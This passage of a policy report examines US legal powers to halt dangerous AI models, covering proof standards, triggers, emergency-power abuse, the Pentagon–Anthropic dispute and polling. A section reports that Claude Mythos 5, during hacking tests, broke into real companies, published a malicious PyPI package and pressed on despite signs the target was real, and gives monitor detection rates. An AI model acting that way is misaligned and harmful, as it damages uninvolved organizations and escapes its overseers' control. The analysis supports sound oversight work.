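Judges mainly use the substantial-evidence standard to review someone else's decision. Suppose the Secretary may halt a model if it is more likely than not that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Three of five evaluators conclude that it can, the Secretary agrees, and the developer sues. The judge finds the other two evaluators more convincing but still upholds the order, because a reasonable official could have sided with the three. Congress therefore has to choose one standard for the official and another for the court's review, and a strict standard for the official has little effect if the court's review is very lenient. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the court would decide for itself, so one standard would be enough.

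Congress also has to define what the official must prove. An official could have clear and convincing evidence of a 5 percent chance of disaster, just as an engineer can be nearly certain that a dam has a one-in-twenty chance of failing this winter. Officials will rarely be able to prove in time that a model will cause mass deaths, but they may be able to prove that it poses a serious risk, even under a strict standard. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about psychiatric confinement. It required clear and convincing evidence but not proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatrists might never be able to predict danger with that much certainty.

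### Why "imminent" suits a mine better than a training run

Many emergency laws require an imminent danger or hazard. In mining law, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before the operator can fix it. This test works well for methane, which can explode during the current shift.

The danger from a training run builds up over months. Suppose that in the third month of a five-month run, tests show that the model is getting close to being able to design a pathogen. It cannot hurt anyone this week, because someone would first have to finish it, release or steal it, and then misuse it. By the time the danger is plainly imminent, the model may be on a thief's computer, and an order to stop training would be useless.

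Courts have sometimes read "imminent" broadly. In a 1972 pesticide case, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a hazard could be imminent if serious harm was likely during the year or two that ordinary proceedings would take. A judge might read an AI law the same way, but officials could not count on it.

The wording of the threshold matters, and Anthropic's own proposals have differed on it. In June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company wanted governments to be able to act on a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the October draft as requiring a foreseeable, imminent risk. The half-trained model could well meet the first threshold but would probably not meet the second. A better test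 for halting training would be whether waiting for an ordinary hearing would make the harm substantially harder to prevent.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in every 1,000 training runs is seriously dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe runs. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged runs, or about 8 percent, are therefore dangerous, even though the test seems very accurate.

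Suppose officials estimate an 8 percent chance that a training run is dangerous. If they had to show that it was more likely than not dangerous, they could not stop it. But suppose also that a halt costs $30 billion and would avert a $3 trillion loss if the danger is real. The halt is then worth ordering whenever the chance of danger is above 1 percent, since 1 percent of $3 trillion is $30 billion. At 8 percent, it avoids an expected loss of $240 billion.

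The answer changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance that a flagged run is dangerous | Chance needed to justify a halt | Worth halting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 1% | Yes |
| Danger in 1 of 100 runs | 47.6% | 1% | Yes |
| Danger in 1 of 10,000 runs | 0.9% | 1% | No, narrowly |
| Test wrongly flags 0.1% of safe runs | 47.4% | 1% | Yes |
| Test wrongly flags 10% of safe runs | 0.9% | 1% | No, narrowly |
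| Disaster would cost $300 billion | 8.3% | 10% | No |
| Halt would prevent only one disaster in ten | 8.3% | 10% | No |
| A second, independent test also flags the run | 89% | 1% | Yes |

If a rival is training a similar model, stopping one company may only delay the danger. It is easy to overlook that a halt might prevent only one disaster in ten, which makes it worth much less than the size of the disaster suggests.

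Evaluators can estimate how often a safety test wrongly flags safe models by running it on models that people have used for years without disaster, but they cannot measure how often it detects catastrophic ones because no confirmed examples exist. The estimated loss is also easy to inflate. An official who assumed a loss of $300 trillion could justify a halt on a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The law should therefore set a minimum probability rather than let officials derive one from their own estimates of the loss.

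Still, the example is a good argument against requiring officials to show that a disaster is more likely than not. The same Washington court accepted this kind of reasoning in 1976, when it upheld limits on lead in gasoline on the grounds that a more severe harm can justify action at a lower probability.

### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | What it detects | How it errs | Who controls the data |
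|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Harmful or alarming things a model has already done | Late, and silent about anything nobody noticed | Mostly the developer, sometimes victims or government testers |
| Capability evaluations | What a model can do in a test | Miss abilities the testers fail to draw out, and exaggerate others | The developer, unless outsiders have full access |
| Measures of AI doing AI research | How fast new dangers might appear | Can rise without much faster progress | The developer |
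| Training compute | The size of a run | Says little about danger, and goes out of date | The developer and its cloud provider |
| Whistleblower testimony | Problems a company hides or ignores | Partial knowledge, grievances, fear of retaliation | The employee, though the company holds the documents |

Incident reports depend on someone looking for incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. None of the three had contacted Anthropic, and the two it could reach had not detected the intrusions, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light while staff were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organization.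 Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, and a closer review of those found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Fewer than one flag in a million pointed to a serious incident, which illustrates the base-rate problem.

Government testers can supply some of this information independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5 in August.

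Capability evaluations are the most useful trigger for halting a training run because they can give a warning before anyone is hurt. But the field is immature. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favor of mandatory verification, argues for licensing private verifiers on the ground that the necessary tests "don't exist yet". This claim is too strong for hacking, where developers run many tests, but even there Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how badly its models could behave.

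The evaluator's independence matters as much as the test. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, laboratories could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and Hashim points out that evaluators could certify themselves. Bullock expects company-paid auditors under a similar Illinois law to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Giving evaluators direct access to a laboratory's systems is better. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes such an arrangement, but it is voluntary. METR's separate agreement to investigate the hacking incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. A halt law could make such access compulsory.

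Measuring how much AI contributes to AI research is a newer idea. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework lists AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks. Officials could track how many research tasks agents finish unaided, or how much sooner a laboratory reaches a given result with their help. These measures can diverge, because if experiments are waiting for chips, agents could write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up its research much. A sharp rise in either measure is a good reason to test more often and shorten reporting deadlines, but it is weak evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

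Training compute is easier to verify from outside because cloud companies and electricity suppliers can see large runs, but LawAI warns that better algorithms can make compute thresholds obsolete. A threshold is useful for deciding which developers must report and submit to tests, but it is a poor basis for ordering a halt.

Whistleblowers can reveal what none of the other triggers would show, such as a dangerous test that managers decided not to run. But the law may discourage them from speaking. Bullock notes that the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law, while a separate bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would also protect those who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger. The difference matters because training a dangerous model may break no law. One employee's word should be enough to start an inspection within hours,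 and perhaps a very short halt if the inspectors find missing or altered records.

### The same transcripts, read twice

Anthropic's two accounts of its incidents show how much a finding can depend on interpretation. In each test, the company had asked Claude to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. It had also told Claude that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

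On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the company largely accepted those statements as sincere. On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that assessment and attributed the behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

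New experiments on the old transcripts did the most to change the company's view. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model settled on its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. With those signs, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

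In July, Anthropic emphasized that its newest model stopped on its own once it realized it was attacking a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the same model stopped only about 5 or 6 percent of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

An automated monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the model's written reasoning along with the actions, and about half when it was given only the actions.

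The September reading is better supported but not final. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, and METR had not yet reported. In later simulations, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 percent for two newer models. Those models correctly identified the environment as fake, so the figures may not predict what they would do outside it.

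If an official had needed to show in July that Mythos 5 was more likely than not misaligned, Anthropic could have used its first account as a strong defense. The government's best evidence would have been Anthropic's second account, which came 41 days later. A 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, if issued when the first account appeared, would have had four days left at that point.

The basic facts changed much less. In both accounts, a model broke into a real company without permission. A trigger for the first few days should therefore depend on what a model did or can do, and its beliefs and goals can wait for the longer investigation. The Kill Switch draft's loss-of-control trigger instead depends on the system's goal.

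### Automatic triggers or official judgment

An automatic trigger requires a halt whenever a measurement crosses a set threshold. It is fast and predictable, and it leaves officials no discretion to help friends or punish enemies. But in the worked example, halting every flagged run would stop about eleven safe runs for each dangerous one. Developers would also learn to keep their measurements just under the threshold, for instance by testing less thoroughly.

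Officials using their own judgment can consider facts that a rule leaves out, such as whether a model was attacking real computers or a copy built for a test. But judgment is slower than a rule and easier to abuse, and officials may hesitate when the evidence is ambiguous.

Automatic triggers make most sense where a false alarm does little harm. Anthropic has installed monitors that halt its training and evaluation runs when a model probes the limits of its isolated environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. A false alarm from one of these monitors may delay work by a few hours. A law could require such monitors at every large developer, with an automatic report to the government, and let officials decide on longer halts.

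A law can also let developers proceed automatically. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a proposed framework that would require the Commerce Department's testing center to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if the center missed its deadline. An understaffed center would then approve models by default. A halt that expires before evaluators finish their tests would have the same effect.

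### A scale that rises with length and breadth

Longer and wider halts cost more, so they should need stronger proof. Applied to the schedule suggested earlier for sharing the decision, the scale might look like this:

| Halt | What officials would have to show |
|---|---|
| One model or training run, first 14 days | Reasonable belief, based on specific facts, that the chance of a catastrophe is at least 1 percent |
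| The same halt, next 90 days | That this is more likely than not, using tests done since the halt began |
| Each later extension | Clear and convincing evidence of the same risk, or proof that the developer has obstructed the tests |
| A pause covering every developer | That the chance of a catastrophe is more likely than not at least 5 percent, and that the danger is common to their models |

The 5 percent comes from the same arithmetic. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If halting each one costs $30 billion, a general pause costs $150 billion, or 5 percent of a $3 trillion loss.

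In the example, officials could use the first 14 days to run a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's. Of the 1,089 flagged runs, it would clear 989 safe ones and 9 dangerous ones. The other 91 halts would continue, 81 of them for dangerous runs. The number of safe runs facing a long halt would fall from 999 to 10. Each cleared run would still have a 0.9 percent chance of being dangerous, just below the point at which a halt does more good than harm.

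Like Ackerman's rising majorities, this scale could end a halt while the model is still dangerous. This is most likely with an unfinished model, because the ability officials fear may not have appeared yet. Officials could then let training resume in short stages and test the model after each one, instead of choosing between a permanent halt and no halt.

### Whether low standards invite arbitrary orders

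Critics of the June order against Anthropic's models fear that officials who need little evidence will act on whim. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who predict that arbitrary, unexplained orders "will make companies slow-walk new models". A 1 percent threshold could make this worse, because nearly every frontier model can do something alarming, and an official could probably find a test result to justify halting almost any of them.

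A low standard of evidence can still be specific. In Transformer's opinion piece against the June order, Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian complains that the order came with no published threshold, technical finding or independent review. Congress could require all three even if the government needed only a reasonable belief to order a halt. If the law named the tests in advance and applied them to every developer, a company ordered to halt could show that a rival had scored just as badly and was still operating. Anthropic compared its model with others after the order, but there was no official standard to measure them against.

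This reply is convincing for long halts but less so for the first two weeks. If honest officials are wrong about eleven times out of twelve, observers can infer almost nothing about why officials halted a model from the fact that it turned out to be safe, and a dishonest order would look like another false alarm. That is a good reason to keep halts that require little evidence very short, and to have someone outside the government check whether some companies' models are halted more often than their test results would predict.

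## Misuse and emergencies that never end

Dishonest uses of emergency power are hard to count, but the length of emergencies is easier to measure because US presidents have had to publish every declaration of a national emergency since 1976.

### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in force, as the journalist Becky Little recounts for History.com. Franklin Roosevelt had declared the oldest during the bank panic of 1933. In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to end all four and keep presidents from accumulating more.

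To declare an emergency under the Act, the president sends Congress a proclamation, publishes it and names the statutes that officials will use. Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that the emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The Act does not define an emergency or list the powers that a declaration opens, which come from other laws. The Brennan Center counts 137 such powers, including one that lets officials waive rules on dumping garbage at sea, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

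Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority vote in both chambers, through a resolution that never went to the president. The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha* made such resolutions ineffective, so in 1985 Congress replaced them with one that the president can veto. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of the 100 senators. Congress ended the COVID-19 national emergency in April 2023 without having to override a veto, because President Biden signed the resolution.

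The Preamble counts 48 emergencies. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, citing the Brennan Center, reports that 25 have lasted at least ten years. If nearly all of those are among the 48, the median emergency is roughly ten years old. The oldest dates from November 14, 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property, and it has outlasted Roosevelt's bank emergency. Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 33 declarations from that day to September 14, 2001. Nine of those emergencies were still in force in June 2026.

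Presidents have also used an emergency in place of a law that Congress failed to renew. An emergency declared in August 2001 kept the export regulations in force after the statute authorizing them lapsed. Congress gave the regulations a permanent basis in 2018, but presidents have continued to renew the emergency.

These figures somewhat overstate the risk for AI, because most of the long emergencies are sanctions on foreigners, who have little influence in Washington, while an American developer with an idle model would fight every renewal. The default still matters, though, because an emergency under the Act continues if the president signs a notice and Congress does nothing. A halt under the draft AI Kill Switch Act would continue without even a notice.

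### Misuse in other countries

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) studied 853 emergency declarations and identified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies violated their constitutions more often than democracies did. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. That may be because each extra requirement is one more rule to break, or because governments skip steps they find slow. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, by contrast, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that permissive emergency provisions raised the risk.

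Breaking a constitutional rule does not necessarily hurt anyone. *Emergencies*, an earlier study by the same two economists, looked instead at deaths in natural disasters. It covers up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, in years when a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. The economists scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the extra powers it gives the government in an emergency, such as suspending rights, dissolving parliament, seizing property and censoring the media. They estimated how deaths varied with this score, adjusting for the number of people affected, population, income, type of government and other factors.

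The score's coefficient was 0.807, with deaths measured on a logarithmic scale. This implies that, in disasters of similar size, a country granting all the powers would have about 2.2 times as many deaths as a country granting none, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.3 to 4 times. The power to suspend rights contributed most to the result. How easily a government could declare an emergency had no clear relationship with deaths.

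Bjørnskov and Voigt interpret this as a sign that governments exploit disasters for other purposes. They treat the effect as causal because disasters strike at random and because countries with more disasters have not written more permissive constitutions. But countries do not choose constitutions at random, and one with unaccountable leaders might both give them broad emergency powers and build poor flood defenses. The association was also not significantly different when governments had declared an emergency, which is some evidence against the theory that misuse of the powers caused the deaths. The study is a good reason not to assume that more power saves lives, but it provides very little evidence about how often American officials would misuse a narrow power over a few companies.

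### The border wall

A pretext is a stated legal reason that hides an official's real purpose. In February 2019, after a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for border fencing instead of the $5.7 billion he had requested. Trump declared a national emergency the day he signed the spending bill, and used it to claim $3.6 billion meant for military construction. He told reporters, "I didn't need to do this," and said he wanted to build the wall faster.

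The House voted 245–182 and the Senate 59–41 to end the emergency. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

Opponents had more success in court, but it came late. A federal appeals court held in October 2020 that the military construction law did not allow the spending. Courts had let building continue during the appeals, and President Biden ended the emergency three months later, before the Supreme Court could decide whether the spending was legal. The judges who ruled against the government relied on the spending laws, and none held that the emergency was a pretext, even though President Trump had come close to saying so.

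### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, left a fuller record of motives. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on February 24, 2026, at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential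 to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. Hegseth relied on two standby powers for excluding risky suppliers, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The 2010 statute at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo written after the February announcements. Its author wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The author also worried that the company could disable its model during a military operation, but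 Anthropic had no access to models it had delivered. The day after the designation, the memo's author emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel reached the opposite result, 2–1, under a 2018 statute. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority focused on what the company does, not why. On this reading, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception.

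Neither ruling is final. The government said it would appeal Lin's decision, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the other case, which was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

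Lin's account of the motive fits the documents better. The department had a legitimate reason to avoid a supplier whose terms it disliked. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. But the department could have bought from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Thayer's argument also does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

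### How courts test a stated reason

Judges normally accept an agency's explanation if the evidence supports it. The leading exception is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his department had looked for an agency to request it. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the explanation was "contrived" and sent the decision back, and the administration dropped the question.

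This test is hard for a challenger to meet. The challenger has to show that the stated reason was not genuine. Proving that politics played a part is not enough, because officials may have several reasons for a decision. Judges also usually look only at the agency's official file, and they want a strong showing of bad faith before going beyond it.

When the government cites national security, judges are even less willing to question its explanation. Much of the evidence in such cases is secret, judges have little expertise in assessing it, and a mistake could cost lives. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite Trump's earlier calls to keep Muslims out, because the order had a plausible security purpose. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued. In a passage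 quoted by Krumins and Ligon, the court weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

Courts that defer to the government can let a weak reason pass. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as calling Claude "a fundamental black box". The same description fits every frontier model, so it cannot explain why the department singled out one developer.

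A company could not use the pretext test against an export-control order or a provisional halt under the FRONTIER Act, because the test comes from the Administrative Procedure Act. The company could still claim retaliation under the First Amendment, as Anthropic did before Lin. It would have to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the order, and the government would then have to prove that it would have issued the order anyway. Anthropic had unusually good evidence because Trump and Hegseth had posted their anger on social media, and more discreet officials would leave much less.

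### Ways to abuse a halt power

| Abuse | What it might look like | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing a disfavored company | Halting a model after its developer criticizes the president | The same published tests for all comparable models |
| Favoring a rival | Timing a halt to give a competitor two months alone in the market | Short expiry, and compensation if the halt was unfounded |
| Extracting concessions | Lifting a halt only if the company accepts a military contract | Published findings that state the conditions for lifting the order |
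| Taking the model | Securing the weights as evidence, then using them for intelligence work | A bar on government use of a halted model, except to test its safety |

The Pentagon dispute is a precedent for the first and third abuses. It also made the later Commerce order look more like retaliation. Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth celebrated that order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. His remark does not prove retaliation, because a different department issued the order. Still, a published test applied to every developer would have made the suspicion easier to check. The evidence of favoritism is weaker. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, but that could equally mean that the Pentagon needed a replacement.

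Equal-treatment rules have worked when judges had a comparison to make. The Supreme Court blocked New York's limits on worship largely because nearby businesses faced no limits. Congress could create such a comparison for AI by requiring officials to test rival models within two weeks of a halt and explain any difference in treatment.

Time limits on emergency powers held in Michigan, where legislators had to approve an extension, but have mostly failed under the National Emergencies Act, which lets presidents renew their own declarations.

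Published findings did not prevent the census decision or the supply-chain designation, but they helped judges undo the census decision and, in Lin's court, the designation. A judge can check an official's reason against emails and dates only if the official had to commit to one. Some evidence about a dangerous model would have to stay secret, but a judge could read it in private.

Courts have long awarded compensation for government seizures. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay a coal company for losses from running its mine during the Second World War. But such payments generally come from the Treasury rather than the responsible official's budget, so they do more to compensate companies than to deter officials from misusing their power. Paying for every halt would also reward companies for building dangerous models. It would make more sense to pay only when a court finds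 that officials had no adequate basis for the order.

A bar on government use is the least certain of these safeguards. Census law has a roughly similar bar, which forbids officials to use people's answers for anything but statistics. Congress suspended that protection in 1942, and the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington. A physical barrier would be harder to remove in a panic than a legal one. If government evaluators tested a halted model only on the developer's computers, no agency would have a copy to misuse.

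### Whether a narrow law would reduce abuse

Supporters of standby legislation could reply that officials can already abuse their power. The border-wall emergency, the supply-chain designation and the June order all relied on laws Congress wrote for other purposes. Rejecting an AI halt law would leave those laws in place.

Lin's ruling supports this reply. The 2010 statute required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and the record did not show that the department had considered any. A judge can enforce a requirement like that without deciding how dangerous a model is or what an official was thinking. A halt law could include several such requirements.

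But Hegseth relied on two statutes and lost under only one. An official who could not meet the conditions of a halt law might turn to export controls. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the new law the only route to a halt, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do, and cover halts that officials justify on other national-security grounds. It would also have to word the law carefully, because the D.C. Circuit majority read "manipulate" and "deny" in the 2018 statute as requiring no hostile intent, and the Kill Switch draft's reference to unintended goals could be read at least as broadly.

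A new law would also deprive companies of a legal argument. At present, a developer can argue that officials have no authority to halt its model, and courts are more receptive to that than to complaints about motive. If Congress grants the authority, the developer may have to prove that the officials' stated reason is a pretext, which will seldom succeed. Officials may also use a power more readily when the law clearly grants it. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

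A narrow law therefore reduces abuse only if its conditions protect companies better than the argument they would lose under it. The FRONTIER Act's conditions probably would, but those in the Kill Switch draft are probably too loose.

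## Polls, votes and lobbying on AI halt powers

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but Congress has not voted on either House halt bill. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, and the president and the House Speaker oppose new restrictions.

### Regulation, a pause and a power to halt

People who want stricter rules for AI may not want a pause, and those who want a pause may not trust an official to order shutdowns. Quinnipiac University (2026) and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) asked about regulation in general. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters to weigh regulation against the risk of falling behind China. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked about a pause, as did a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams.

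| Source | Date and sample | Question in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Released March 30, 2026, adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | No 74%, yes 13% |
| Rutgers | August 2026, adults | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | Strict 59%, minimal 25% |
| Napolitan News Service | March 9–10, 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Which is the bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict rules that might let China lead? | Limited regulation 43%, strict rules 33% |
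| Verasight | July 30–August 4, 2025, 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger rules exist? | Favor 67%, oppose 16% |
| Common Dreams | Early September 2026, more than 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | Support 68%, oppose 25% |

Support looks much weaker when the question mentions a downside. However, these surveys differ in date and sample, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. AIPI, which favors stricter rules, compared wordings more directly in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Support for banning local data centers fell from 57 to 38 percent when voters could choose standards instead. Some people who say they want a ban or a pause may mainly want the government to do something.

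Mentioning China does not always reduce support for caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach over rapid development meant to keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. The Napolitan question suggested that the United States might lose its lead by being cautious, but this one did not.

The Data for Progress question combined two proposals, so nobody can tell how many respondents wanted only one of them. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The two results are compatible if people think of a pause as a delay.

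None of these pollsters asked whether a cabinet secretary should be able to shut down a particular model. The nearest evidence is discouraging for the House bills. Asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent of Balara's respondents chose the industry, 26 percent the states, 24 percent Congress and only 11 percent the president. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, in which 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job.

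Pollsters could measure how much support for a halt power depends on who holds it by splitting a sample at random. They could ask one half whether "the Secretary of Commerce" should be able to halt a model for 45 days if tests show that it could cause mass deaths, and ask the other half the same question about "a federal judge".

### Why popular support has not produced votes

Members of Congress can ignore these majorities partly because AI is a low priority for voters. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI came last among 13 issues, although half of the respondents thought it was moving too fast (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end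 humanity and don't care*).

Polls that ask only about AI can hide how it ranks against other issues. In a poll that Fox News published on May 28, 77 percent of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, but people can sincerely say this and still vote on the cost of living. Whittaker (2026), in *Proceed with Caution*, found that voters worry most about immediate risks to themselves and their families, whereas a halt power addresses a danger that most people have never experienced.

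The summer's incidents seem to have changed opinion very little. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63 percent in February, and Labow reports 64 percent in late September. The comparison is rough because the two organizations offered respondents different answer choices, but a large shift would probably have been visible. These polls do not predict how legislators will vote.

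### What Congress has done

By mid-September, no AI safety bill had nearly enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A House committee had questioned Jeffrey Kessler in July about the order against Anthropic, but the two halt bills had not reached the House floor.

House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China. This objection applies better to the Sanders–Casar bill than to the House halt bills, which would let officials stop one company's model without stopping the industry. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also wrote that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The June order against Anthropic relied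 on a power of that kind, so his position is compatible with halting AI. But it gives him little reason to sign a law that would make officials publish findings and renew their orders.

Senate leaders were less hostile but made no promises. Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but did not know whether it would get "any traction". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was considering a markup, where the committee would amend a bill and vote on it. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to light regulation and to overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

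Supporters of regulation also disagree about overriding state laws. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call says this has made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries nevertheless cited Trahan's work on the bill as an example of what his party was doing about AI.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their mandatory testing program. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm AI agents could do. But Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted past the election.

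Support for a general pause is even weaker among politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His office says the pause in his bill would last until a new federal regulator is running. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that likely Democratic presidential candidates have avoided endorsing his pause. Data centers annoy particular communities, and candidates from both parties have been more willing to back pauses on them.

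### What changes in January 2027

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and get committee time again.

The Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections makes hearings and votes in the House more likely. Solender reports that before the election, Ted Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they regained the House. Such a committee could demand the evidence behind the June order and question developers under oath about incidents.

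Passing a law will remain difficult because most Senate bills need 60 votes and Trump can veto legislation until January 2029. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A bill with real limits on the executive would therefore need many Republican votes, or the president would have to change his mind.

### Companies, employees and opponents

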